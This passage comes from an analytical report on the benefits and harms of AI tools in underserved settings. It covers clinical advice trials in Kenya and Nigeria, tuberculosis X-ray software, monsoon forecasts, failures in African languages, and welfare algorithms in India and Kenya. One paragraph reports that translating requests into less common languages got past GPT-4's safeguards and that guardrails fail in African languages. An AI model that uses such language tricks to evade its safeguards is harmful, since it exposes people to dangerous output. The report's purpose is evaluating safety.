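Penda's officers often failed to stop harmful advice from the first version of AI Consult. According to Agweyu and colleagues' safety review, they adopted 25 of the 115 harmful recommendations in full and 42 in part, or 58% in total. Yet they changed nothing in response to the tool in 62% of all visits, although the two figures aren't fully comparable because good advice sometimes confirms what the officer has already decided. The review also found that the advice had reduced a risk in the officer's original notes in 118 visits, so it helped more often than it did damage, and found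 no patient who had come to harm as a result of the advice.

In the randomised trial, officers more often made the opposite mistake. They fully followed only 20% of the 1,000 red alerts that the panel reviewed, partly followed 57% and ignored 23%. The panel judged the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases. It rated only 82 alerts neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to sound advice, which the officers had presumably ignored or only partly followed.

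Clinicians may not realise how poorly they filter the model's advice. The Nigerian health workers reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of visits, though having to explain each error probably discouraged them from reporting it. When they left the study, 56% agreed that the advice had sometimes contained errors.

Clinicians in these settings probably didn't filter out wrong suggestions well. Someone who could reliably recognise a wrong suggestion about anaemia would already know when to test for it, and wouldn't need much help. A physician could check the advice, but these tools are meant for clinics that don't have one. Giving a clinician the final say is therefore least effective as a safeguard in the clinics with the strongest case for using AI.

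### What this means for the cost of withholding a tool

The harm of withholding a tool depends on how much good it would do, which reviews of patient records probably exaggerate. A language model can make a record fuller and more consistent even if the clinical officer has misunderstood the patient, and a reviewer who sees only the record will rate it higher. When Korom and colleagues had a language model review Penda's records, the measured reduction in treatment errors was 22%, compared with 13% when physicians reviewed them. Replacing human reviewers with AI could therefore make the exaggeration worse.

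Korom and colleagues calculate that AI Consult would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year at Penda, which implies about 400,000 visits a year in total. Going without the tool for a year would probably harm far fewer than 29,000 patients. If the randomised trial's estimate of five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients is right, the tool would prevent about 2,000 failures a year, with a range from 5,200 fewer failures to 400 more. Even in the best case, it would prevent more than five errors in the visit records for each treatment failure it prevented.

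The choice of measure can decide whether a gatekeeper deploys the tool. Suppose a bad tool would cause four extra treatment failures per 1,000 visits, so H is 4. In the record review, the tool prevented 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If the gatekeeper uses that figure for B, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 72), or 5%, and almost any tool would pass. With the trial's estimate of 5 for B, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 5), or 44%. The 5% figure is wrong because B and H have to be in the same unit, and it compares mistakes in records with failures in patients.

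Measuring patient outcomes can also understate the benefit. A count of failures over 14 days misses the value of finding a heart defect early or preventing a stroke ten years later. A gatekeeper should therefore treat the trial's figure as an estimate of only the short-term benefit. But nobody has measured the long-term benefit, and the Nigerian results are a reason not to assume that it is large.

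### Whether the results apply to newer models

Newer models have surpassed those used in all of these studies. The randomised trial ended in July 2025, and its results came out in June 2026. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, the Lagos study, appeared in November 2026, but its health workers had used the free version of ChatGPT in March 2024. Agweyu and colleagues call their trial a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what AI can do.

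A better model would help most where bad advice was the problem. In Nigeria, almost half of the suggestions did not bring the plan closer to the physician's, so there was a lot to improve. More accurate advice would also make it less dangerous to filter out bad suggestions poorly, because there would be fewer of them. The Nigerian study is therefore weak evidence that a current model would fail in the same clinics.

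At Penda, the advice was already mostly good, but officers often didn't act on it. A more capable model might be more persuasive, but it can't make a busy officer read its advice or supply facts that nobody has recorded. Abaluck and colleagues tested the effect of missing information by replacing the health worker's description of the patient with the physician's. The model's advice on laboratory tests got somewhat better, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved away from the physician's plan. It is unknown whether a newer model would make better use of the same description.

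A clinic may not use the best available model. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because clinical officers find it hard to act on advice that arrives after they have explained the treatment to the patient. Models that reason for longer may give better answers, but too late to be useful.

A ministry can't repeat a trial of nearly 10,000 patients for every new model. The Nigerian design is easier to repeat, since it took four months and put no patient at risk from the model's advice. Researchers could also run a new model on the health workers' saved notes and compare its suggestions with the physicians' plans and the laboratory results. This would take days and would show whether the advice had improved, but not whether health workers would follow the right parts of it.

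## Tools with a measurable output: tuberculosis X-rays and monsoon forecasts

Doctors who reviewed a language model's advice on the same patients often disagreed about whether it was good. Software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays is easier to judge, because it does one job and a laboratory test can show whether it was right. Monsoon forecasts are even easier to judge, because everyone can see when the rain arrives.

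### From X-ray to diagnosis

About 10.8 million people fell ill with tuberculosis in 2023, and health services failed to diagnose or report 2.7 million of them. A chest X-ray can reveal the disease early, but many of the worst-affected places have few radiologists. AI software can read a digital X-ray and return a score, usually from 0 to 100, for how strongly the image suggests tuberculosis. The screening programme chooses a cut-off, and people who score above it give a sputum sample for a molecular test such as Xpert, which detects the bacterium's DNA. Those who test positive start treatment.

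The cut-off determines how many cases the programme misses and how many tests it uses. *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025) measured CAD4TB's accuracy at different cut-offs, using data from five community studies in South Africa. A cut-off of 5 caught 90% of people with tuberculosis and correctly cleared 44.9% of those without it. A cut-off of 10 caught 85% and correctly cleared 54.1%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 people, of whom 20 have tuberculosis.

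| Per 1,000 people screened | Cut-off of 5 | Cut-off of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 18 | 17 |
| Missed cases | 2 | 3 |
| False alarms | 540 | 450 |
| Confirmatory tests needed | 558 | 467 |

Lowering the cut-off from 10 to 5 finds one more case and uses 91 more tests, so a person who scores between 5 and 10 has a 1 in 91 chance of having tuberculosis. By the rule used for the deployment threshold, testing that person is worthwhile if finding a case is worth more than 90 times the cost of an unnecessary test.

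If only 5 people in 1,000 have tuberculosis, the lower cut-off requires about 370 more tests for each extra case found. At an illustrative $10 per test, finding each extra case costs $3,700 instead of $910. The lower cut-off may therefore be wasteful in a remote village even if it makes sense in a crowded township.

The best cut-off also depends on the supply of tests. Suppose the programme has only 500 tests for the 1,000 people in the table and tests flagged people in the order they arrive. With a cut-off of 5, it runs out of tests before reaching everyone flagged and finds about 16 cases. With a cut-off of 10, it has enough tests and finds 17, even though this stricter cut-off would find fewer cases if tests were unlimited. WHO now recommends molecular tests that primary care clinics can run themselves, and LabMedica's *WHO recommends near-POC tests, tongue swabs and sputum pooling for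 TB diagnosis* describes them as faster and cheaper than many laboratory tests. Where these tests become plentiful, programmes should probably lower their cut-offs.

The false alarm rates in the table may be higher than they would be in a general population. Scott and colleagues drew their comparison group from people who already had symptoms, risk factors or an abnormal X-ray, and many of them would have had damaged lungs for other reasons.

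### How accurate the software is

Since 2021, WHO has conditionally recommended that programmes may use software in place of human readers to interpret chest X-rays for tuberculosis in people aged 15 and over. It rated the certainty of the evidence as low. WHO (2025) kept the recommendation in the same form in a later guideline. In June 2025, WHO approved six products that had met its standards in an independent evaluation, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). The approval doesn't cover children under 15, and anyone the software flags still needs a confirmatory test before treatment.

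Accuracy varies widely between products. In *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (2026), Worodria, Castro and colleagues tested seven products on X-rays from 3,901 adults in seven countries who had gone to a clinic after coughing for at least two weeks. With each product set to catch 90% of cases, the best one correctly cleared 73.5% of people without tuberculosis and the worst 30.9%. Per 1,000 people without the disease, the best product would give 265 false alarms and the worst 691. Only three products reached 70%, the minimum in WHO's 2014 target, which it has since replaced.

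Adjusting the cut-off to the patient seems to help less than choosing a good product. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, screened 52,835 people in Uganda with the product qXR. It caught an estimated 75.0% of tuberculosis cases with a single cut-off for everyone and 76.9% with separate cut-offs by age and sex, at the same rate of false alarms. Separate cut-offs cost almost nothing to use once somebody has worked them out, so they may still be worth adopting.

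### Whether patients are better off

Accurate software helps a patient only if treatment follows. MacPherson, Webb and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in Malawi, *Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough* (2021). They assigned 1,462 adults who came to a clinic with a cough to usual care, an HIV test, or an HIV test plus an X-ray read by an older version of CAD4TB. They followed the patients for 56 days.

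| | Usual care | HIV test | HIV test and X-ray software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started tuberculosis treatment | 5 of 473 | 8 of 492 | 15 of 497 |
| Median wait for those treated | 11 days | 6 days | 1 day |
| Untreated tuberculosis at day 56 | 2 of 382 | 4 of 414 | 2 of 410 |
| Deaths | 3 of 420 | 3 of 450 | 4 of 450 |

Patients who got both the HIV test and the X-ray started tuberculosis treatment significantly sooner than those in usual care. But the fairest way to test the software is to compare them with patients who got only the HIV test, and the difference in time to treatment between those two groups could be due to chance. Both groups also had a better quality of life than patients in usual care, by about the same amount. There were far too few deaths to show whether the software saved lives.

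Tuberculosis was less common in the trial than the researchers expected, and the cut-off for flagging an X-ray was too low for the clinic. It flagged 68% of the people who had an X-ray, and 279 sputum tests found 12 cases. Over the eight weeks, X-ray screening and HIV testing together cost about $4,620 for each extra year of healthy life, in a country with an annual income of about $400 per person. The long-run cost per healthy year is probably lower, since eight weeks is too short to count most of the deaths and infections that early treatment prevents.

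*Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology* (Reither, Vanobberghen and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, which took the software to people's homes and screened 20,023 adults in South Africa and Lesotho whether or not they felt ill. The trial tested whether a cheap blood test for inflammation could reduce the number of sputum tests. The software alone found 72 cases at $5,454 each, while the software combined with the blood test found only 60 at $7,486 each. Testing everyone's sputum would have found more cases, at an estimated $6,961 each.

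Of the 100 people with confirmed tuberculosis by day 56, 46 had no cough, fever, weight loss or night sweats. A clinic that waits for patients with symptoms would not have found them at that stage. This is the best evidence in the trial that withholding the software could cause harm through missed cases. But every participant had the X-ray, so the trial can't show how much the screening improved anyone's health.

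Accuracy is still better evidence of improved health for tuberculosis than for AI Consult. Treatment cures most tuberculosis patients, so someone with a confirmed case who starts treatment early has very likely benefited, whereas a fuller clinical record is much weaker evidence that a patient benefited.

### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

In much of India, farmers plant when the monsoon arrives. If they plant after a few days of early rain and a long dry spell follows, the crop may fail. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly text messages giving the probability that lasting rain would start in their area in each of the coming weeks.

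In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) explain how they built the forecasts, taking unusual care over the baseline. Forecasters usually compare a new method with the historical average date, but a farmer can also see whether the rain has come yet. In one area, the historical dates alone give a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after June 26. If the rains haven't started by June 26, the chance is 42%. A new model that gave 30% would look like an improvement on the 9%, but it would mislead a farmer who already expected rain soon.

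The researchers therefore decided not to send any forecast that couldn't beat this updated expectation. On their own, the AI weather models failed this test when forecasting more than a week ahead. A statistical combination of the updated expectation and two AI models, one from Google and one from a European forecasting centre, passed it. For 2000–2024, the combination's errors one week ahead were about 15% smaller than those of the updated expectation, as measured by the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast error. The advantage shrank for forecasts further ahead but lasted out to four weeks.

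In 2025, a difficult season to forecast, the monsoon reached mainland India eight days early, then stopped moving north for more than two weeks. The forecasts predicted the pause, but some messages came too late to be useful. In seven of the 28 areas that received forecasts, the rains had already started, by the researchers' definition, before the first message went out. Aitken and colleagues leave late messages out of their accuracy figures, which is reasonable for judging the model, but an assessment of the service should include them.

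The evidence on what farmers did is weaker. Call centres surveyed farmers in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, and 31–52% said they had changed their crops, inputs, sowing dates or land preparation, according to Voice&Data's *AI adoption accelerates in agriculture with new govt measures*. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have changed their plans anyway in such an unusual season. But earlier randomised experiments found that forecasts affect farmers' decisions, so the forecasts probably caused some of these changes.

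No published result shows how the 2025 forecasts affected farmers' incomes. Aitken and colleagues argue that one season's income would be the wrong measure. A farmer who hears that a dry spell is likely might buy drought-tolerant seed that yields less in a good year. If the rain comes on time, she earns less, but the decision was still sensible, just as insurance is worth having in a year without a fire. They propose instead to measure whether farmers change their decisions.

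Judging a forecast by whether farmers change their decisions makes sense for a single season, but only if they understand the forecast. A farmer who mistakes a 30% chance of rain for a promise also changes her decision. Randomly choosing which villages get forecasts, then comparing incomes between the two groups over several seasons, would be slower but more convincing.

### Why a narrow tool is easier to approve

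A gatekeeper can measure the accuracy of X-ray software before any patient depends on it. The Geneva foundation FIND tests new products on a collection of X-rays, mostly from low- and middle-income countries, for which it has laboratory results. About 500 X-rays from people with tuberculosis are enough to measure a 90% detection rate to within three percentage points, whereas a proper trial of AI Consult's safety would need well over 100,000 patients. This comparison overstates the X-ray software's advantage, because a trial that counted deaths from tuberculosis would also have to be very large. But FIND can test each new version of the software on the same images, while Penda would need new patients to test a new version of AI Consult.

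The tool's single stated purpose also helps. WHO's *Screening and Triage of TB using Computer Aided Detection Software* sets minimum performance for that purpose and says products that don't comply will be removed from WHO's list. A general assistant would need a separate standard for every illness it might advise on.

The confirmatory test limits the damage from false alarms. If the software wrongly flags a healthy person, the usual result is an unnecessary sputum test, so H is small and the deployment threshold is low. Bad advice from a general assistant can lead a patient to take the wrong drug without any confirmatory test in between.

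Forecasts get checked in public. When India's weather service misjudged the start of the 2026 monsoon, Deccan Chronicle's *Monsoon* (2026) had criticised the error by early June. That forecast was separate from the 2025 messages, but an AI forecast would face the same scrutiny. The weather service launched its own AI monsoon model that May, as Mukherjee (2026) reported in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*.

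Narrow tools don't necessarily do more good than general ones. In Malawi, a radiologist also read the X-rays and called back patients with other abnormalities, which a tuberculosis score alone could have missed. A ministry that approves only what is easy to measure could reject a general assistant that would help many more people.

### What can still go wrong

Accuracy can change when the equipment changes. Early in their trial, Reither and colleagues had to reset the cut-offs because scores depended heavily on the X-ray machine. Even afterwards, the software sent 30.2% of people in Lesotho for a sputum test but only 9.3% in South Africa. A clinic that buys a new machine or installs an update could therefore start missing cases, or run out of tests, even if the cut-off stays the same. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026) recommends recording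 the software version and rechecking accuracy after each major update.

Good average accuracy can also hide poor accuracy for some patients. Scott and colleagues compared pairs of people, one with tuberculosis and one without. The software gave the person with tuberculosis the higher score 85% of the time among people without HIV, but only 76% of the time among people with HIV, who are at much greater risk from tuberculosis. Worodria and colleagues found that setting a separate cut-off score for each group evened out many such differences, but not for people with HIV, people over 50 or people who had had tuberculosis before.

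Missed cases are hard to count because programmes rarely test people with low scores. Sung and colleagues tested only those who scored at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and assumed that 0.1% of the rest had tuberculosis. If the true share were 0.3%, the software would have caught a little over 60% of cases instead of 75%. A programme could estimate the true share by testing a random sample of people with low scores, but measuring such a small share would take thousands of the tests that the software is supposed to save.

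Some people also miss the X-ray or drop out after it. In South Africa and Lesotho, 36% of the adults in participating households were absent when the team came, and just over half of those absent were men, who are more likely than women to have tuberculosis. Of the 78 people the team diagnosed at enrolment, 70 were on treatment eight weeks later. That is a good result, but the trial had staff to follow patients up, and a routine programme might lose more. Similarly, a correct warning of a dry spell is of little use to a farmer who has already planted and can't afford more seed.

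## How AI causes harm where oversight and recourse are weak

The researchers in South Africa and Lesotho noticed that their tuberculosis software needed new cut-offs, but an ordinary clinic might never have found out. Underserved settings often lack both the people who would catch an AI system's mistakes and the courts or complaints offices that could put them right. The same fault can therefore last longer and do more damage there.

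### Languages with little training data

Language models learn mainly from web text, very little of which is in African languages. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) looked at a collection of more than 4 billion non-English web documents. Russian made up 13.3% of it, and all African languages together made up less than 0.5%.

*HealMed* (2026) measured the medical accuracy of AI models in nine languages. Its researchers translated 1,000 medical questions from English into eight other languages, and two medical experts checked each translation. On questions with fixed answers, the average accuracy of 14 models was 15.4 percentage points lower in Swahili than in English, and 28.9 points lower in Zulu.

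The averages combine models that performed very differently. The five commercial models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 79% to 84% in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, only 1.9 to 5.5 points below their scores in the other six languages. None of the other nine models, including those built for medicine, scored above 60% in these three languages. A clinic with a good internet connection can therefore avoid much of the problem in Swahili by choosing a better model. But Swahili is one of the best served of Africa's more than 2,000 languages.

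Clinics without a reliable connection may have to use small models that run on an ordinary computer. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked five of these models and Google's Gemini 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. They asked each question in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. One question was whether a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months can stop a six-month treatment. Stopping early can make the disease resistant to drugs.

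Two Hausa speakers compared the answers with Nigeria's national guidelines. A correct answer scored 2 points, a partially correct one 1, a wrong or unintelligible one 0, and a harmful one −1.

| | Average score in English | Average score in Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Five offline models | 1.57 | −0.03 |
| Gemini | 2.00 | 1.75 |

In the first count, 5% of the offline models' English answers and 38% of their Hausa answers were harmful. The Hausa figure fell to 25% after the researchers settled a disagreement about garbled replies to emergencies. The study covered only 128 answers, and some requests to Gemini failed. But the second speaker, working alone, found the same large gap between Gemini and the offline models. Clinics with the worst connections may therefore get worse advice, because they are more likely to rely on offline models.

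Translation software can make more alarming errors. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a panel of 40 scientists, gives examples from Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Software turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The panel concludes that AI isn't ready for high-stakes use in a language until somebody has adapted it to that language and tested it. It also cites studies suggesting that the gap in performance between languages isn't narrowing. The results from *HealMed* suggest that the panel is too pessimistic about the best models in Swahili and Zulu, but it may well be right about smaller languages.

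Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add a guardrail, a second model that screens what users ask. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested both with safe and unsafe requests in ten African languages. Nearly half the guardrails scored 53% or less at telling the two apart, when guessing would score about 50%. The chatbots often failed to help with unsafe requests only because their replies were in such broken language, so this protection would disappear as soon as they learned the language better.

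*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports another test, in which a small model gave unsafe answers to none of 75 requests in English and 35 of 375 (9%) in five other languages. A second model labelled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones, so the 9% figure is rough. In 2023, researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by translating requests into less common languages. The tests aren't directly comparable, but safeguards have probably improved a good deal since then.

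### Advice that nobody can follow

Even correct advice is of little use if the clinic cannot act on it. In 2020 Emma Beede and colleagues at Google published a study of Thai clinics where nurses used the company's software to check retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. In the first six months, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to read, often because the clinics had no properly darkened room. Those patients had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or time off work. Rejecting poor images is sensible caution and would cause little trouble in a well-equipped hospital.

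Software for the same disease has screened more than 600,000 people in India. The United Nations panel says it helped save thousands of them from blindness, because a care network already existed to treat the patients it found. In general, the panel finds measurable benefits where referrals, clinical capacity and follow-up were already in place and translation was reliable. This counts against the argument that AI helps most where care is worst, because those places usually lack them.

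The panel claims too much when it says clinical AI has improved outcomes in Kenya. Records improved at Penda, but treatment failure did not fall significantly in the randomised trial.

Missing supplies reduce the benefit of a tool (B) without necessarily reducing its harm (H). In the clinic without a doctor, B was 8, H was 4 and the deployment threshold was 33%. If only a quarter of its patients can get the treatment the tool recommends, B falls to 2 and the threshold rises to 67%.

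A shortage can also make sound advice dangerous. Nigeria's guidelines tell clinicians to confirm malaria with a test before treating it. If an AI tool repeats this advice to a nurse whose clinic has run out of tests, and she follows it literally, she sends a feverish child home untreated, and the child may die of malaria.

### When the average hides the losers

A tool can make some people worse off without changing the average outcome. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Nicholas Otis, Rowan Clarke and colleagues, reports signs of this in a randomised trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some owners could ask a GPT-4 assistant for business advice over WhatsApp, and the others got a standard business guide.

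The trial found no clear effect on average revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial did about 15% better with the assistant, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they seem to have differed in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. This fits the evidence from Nigeria that health workers were poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

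If one shopkeeper earns $200 a month and another earns $50, these percentages mean that the first gains $30 and the second loses $4. An evaluation that added up their income would show a gain of $26, though the poorer shopkeeper is worse off.

The 8% loss needs confirming, since splitting a trial into groups can produce differences by chance. A newer model might also give advice that is harder to misuse. Still, a gatekeeper who sees only an average effect near zero can't tell whether a tool does nothing or helps one group and harms another. Clinical trials could check this by reporting results separately for stronger and weaker clinicians.

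### Welfare cut off by a database match

In the Indian state of Telangana, officials use a system called Samagra Vedika to decide who is too well off for welfare. The system, which state police first used to identify criminals, combines records from several government databases. According to the Pulitzer Center, it wrongly matched a widow's late husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. Officials accepted the match and refused her subsidised food.

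From 2014 to 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. The government at first described everyone affected as a fraudulent claimant. Reporters found that several thousand of the exclusions were mistakes, but they couldn't check every case, so the true number could be much higher. Many of the cancellations may have been correct. The software wasn't responsible for all of them, because the state only began using it on ration cards in 2016, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024).

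The deployment formula also applies to each cancellation. If wrongly cutting off a poor family does 19 times as much harm as feeding a family that doesn't qualify, an official should cancel a card only when at least 95% sure that the family doesn't qualify. A similar name in a car register gives much less certainty than that, and a home visit could have settled the question.

The widow and at least four other women went to the state's High Court. In November 2023 it found two of the petitioners eligible, but they still had to wait for the state to issue new cards, according to The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*. The same court had refused to hear an activist's case on behalf of everyone affected. He went to India's Supreme Court, which ordered officials to check all the cards in the field, according to Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana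 over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards*. Recourse existed, but mainly for people who could find a lawyer. In January 2024 Telangana was still using the software to process new cards.

Kenya's health-insurance means test decides how much people pay, not whether they qualify. Informal workers must contribute 2.75% of their income, but few have records of what they earn, so the Social Health Authority predicts their income from 43 facts about the household, such as its roofing material. The authority wouldn't release the weight it gives each fact, so the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports rebuilt the model from its formula and the survey data behind it. The rebuilt model overestimated the means of 80% of the poorest households and underestimated the means of most of the richest.

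This happens because the model is a linear regression, which pulls its predictions towards the average when the data explain only part of the differences between households. In rural areas, the 43 facts explain 46% of the variation in household spending, measured on a logarithmic scale. A rural household that spends a quarter of the typical amount would, on average, be predicted to spend about half of it (0.25 to the power of 0.46 is 0.53), so it would pay roughly twice what it should. One elderly couple in the survey sometimes skip meals, but they have a radio and a covered toilet. Under the rebuilt model, they would pay more than 2.5 times the correct amount.

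Before the launch in 2024, the authority's own consultants, IDinsight, warned it that the model was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues report that consultants considered the algorithm essentially unfixable. Lighthouse Reports' tests support this. The original model put 54% of low-income households in the right payment band, and the version with IDinsight's proposed changes did so for only 47%.

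Nyambura (2026) reports in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* that the authority maintains the tool is fair and protects poor households. In a statement that Nairobi Leo quotes, the authority points out that 54% of formally employed contributors now pay less. That figure doesn't address the criticism, because the tool sets premiums for people without a salary.

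A better defence of the new scheme is that the old one was also hard on the poor, because it charged informal workers a flat fee whatever they earned. But joining the old scheme was voluntary, while the new one is compulsory. Another defence is that some studies have found that tests of this kind identify poor households better than communities do.

There is therefore good evidence that the test overcharges the poorest, although Lighthouse Reports couldn't examine the real model. Nobody has shown how many people go without care as a result. *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem*, an academic study of the scheme, found wrongful exclusions and mistrust, but it also found that some counties reported more use of health services.

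### Clinicians who get out of practice

An AI tool can also weaken the skills that people need when it isn't available. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had begun using AI to mark possible growths on colonoscopy video. Doctors then used the AI for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

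| | Patients examined | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

When the doctors worked without the AI after getting used to it, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in six fewer patients out of every 100 than before. The researchers suggest that relying on the AI had made the doctors less attentive.

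But this wasn't a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in fewer patients than they had without it a few months earlier. Heavier workloads or healthier patients may therefore explain part of the fall.

A randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey gives some support to the idea that AI can interfere with skill. The United Nations panel reports that an ordinary chatbot improved the students' performance in mathematics practice by 48%, and a version designed to give hints improved it by 127%. In a later test, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had never used AI. The version that gave hints reduced this loss, so it isn't inevitable.

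Neither study involved clinicians in an underserved setting. Skill loss could matter more there, because the power or the connection fails more often and there may be no colleague to ask. It is also one of the losses that persist after a clinic withdraws the tool, which makes a trial harder to reverse.

### Why nobody notices

People can report an AI incident only if they know an AI system was involved. Telangana gave people no notice when it cancelled their cards, and a patient usually can't see what software the clinician is using. Providers of high-risk AI in the European Union will have to report serious incidents, and organisations such as the OECD keep public databases of incidents. But even well-established systems for reporting drug harms miss most of them, and a rural clinic is less likely than a European hospital to contribute reports.

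A victim who does suspect the software needs information to challenge it. Kenya's health authority ignored a request for the means test's formula until the country's ombudsman ordered it to reply. Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) calls systems like Telangana's opaque and says the lack of regulation makes their effects extremely hard to investigate. The company that runs Telangana's system, Samagra Vedika, didn't answer reporters' questions.

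A language model's developer may be on another continent and unable to see the problem. The United Nations panel notes that developers can't monitor models that people download and run themselves. The offline models that did so badly in Hausa are of this kind.

In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) argues that international safety rules take working courts, data protection authorities and a strong press for granted. A published test result can protect people in a country where someone will act on it, but may do very little elsewhere. This is an opinion piece, but it fits the cases from India and Kenya well, since reporters did much of the work of finding the harm in both.

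Official testing can also give false reassurance. Kenya's AI safety institute contributed to tests in Kiswahili that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information by AI agents (*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, 2026). The tests didn't examine whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, but a health official could easily take them to mean that AI is safe in Kiswahili. A separate exercise did test safeguards in Kiswahili, but only on two models (Vij, 2026).

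The UN panel finds that poorer countries are more exposed to AI's risks because they rely on foreign software, have less capacity to limit damage and lack local data. It also warns that most evidence on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking places. A lack of reported harm in a poor country is therefore weak evidence of safety.

AI systems may also go untested for the risk of large disasters. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu et al., 2026) defines a severe AI risk as one that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost a country 5% of its GDP. Leading developers plan for economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A $1 billion loss in a country with a GDP of $20 billion would be severe by the paper's definition but far below the scale developers plan for.

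Ireri and colleagues argue that tests designed for Western conditions could miss disasters that begin when AI becomes part of fragile, interconnected infrastructure. They don't estimate how likely this is. They also think Africa is more likely to expose faults a model has everywhere than to produce new kinds of misaligned AI. Their definition covers only sudden harm, so it would leave out the slow loss of food cards in Telangana.

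### How undetected harm changes the decision

The total harm from a bad tool depends on how long people keep using it. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 visits a month and plans to use a tool for two years. As in the earlier example, the tool prevents 8 serious mistakes per 1,000 visits if it is beneficial and adds 4 if it isn't.

| | Clinic discovers the harm after a month | Nobody discovers the harm |
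|---|---|---|
| Mistakes prevented if the tool is beneficial (B) | 192 | 192 |
| Mistakes added if it is harmful (H) | 4 | 96 |
| Deployment threshold | 2% | 33% |

If there is also nobody to catch the tool's errors at each visit, H is four times as large and the threshold rises to 67%, as before. A gatekeeper who sees a staff shortage only as a reason to deploy the tool will therefore deploy it too readily.

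### Whether human services fail less

Defenders of AI can reply, with good evidence, that human services in these places also fail without anyone noticing. In Kano, most of the health workers' plans contained errors before the language model had given any advice, and the physicians rarely tested for anaemia in patients who seemed to have it. When Telangana began distributing more than 560,000 new food cards in July 2025, its chief minister promised "no bribes, no brokers", according to South First's *‘No bribes, no brokers’* (2025). The promise suggests that welfare applicants had reason to expect both.

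A fault in shared software can affect a whole state, while a careless official harms only the people one office serves. But an engineer can correct the software everywhere at once, and the software can keep a record of each decision. It would be unfair to ban a tool for hidden errors without also looking for them in the service it replaces.

A government could test whether software or officials make more mistakes on welfare applications by randomly assigning each application to one or the other. Inspectors who don't know which group a family is in would then visit a sample of homes, including those of refused families. If officials wrongly refused 10% of eligible families and the software 5%, checking about 450 eligible families in each group would probably reveal the difference. The inspectors should also count ineligible families who were accepted, because a system can avoid wrongful refusals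 by accepting everyone.

For clinical tools, Penda's trial was close to the right comparison, but it was run in a well-run network. A more informative trial would use ordinary public clinics with weak supervision and unreliable supplies. It would follow up every patient, including those who never returned, and report results separately by language and by how well each clinician performed before the trial. To detect skill loss, the researchers could also have clinicians work without the tool on randomly chosen days and compare them with colleagues who had never used it.

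## When developers restrict access to their models

A clinic can run such a trial only with a model that a developer will supply. Developers can offer a model only to selected users or keep it out of certain countries. They can keep its weights on their own servers so that nobody else can copy or alter it. They can also block particular requests or pass them to a weaker model.

A developer's decision about whether to restrict a powerful general model differs from a clinic's decision about AI Consult in who might be harmed. AI Consult might harm the same patients it might help, whereas a powerful general model can harm people who never use it, because somebody else can use it against them.

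### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. A thief could use it to find a bank's weaknesses before the bank had used it to find and repair them. Anthropic decided to withhold the model from the public and give it to organisations that maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The Paypers reports that 12 partners, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, launched the programme, that 40 organisations had access in all, and that Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

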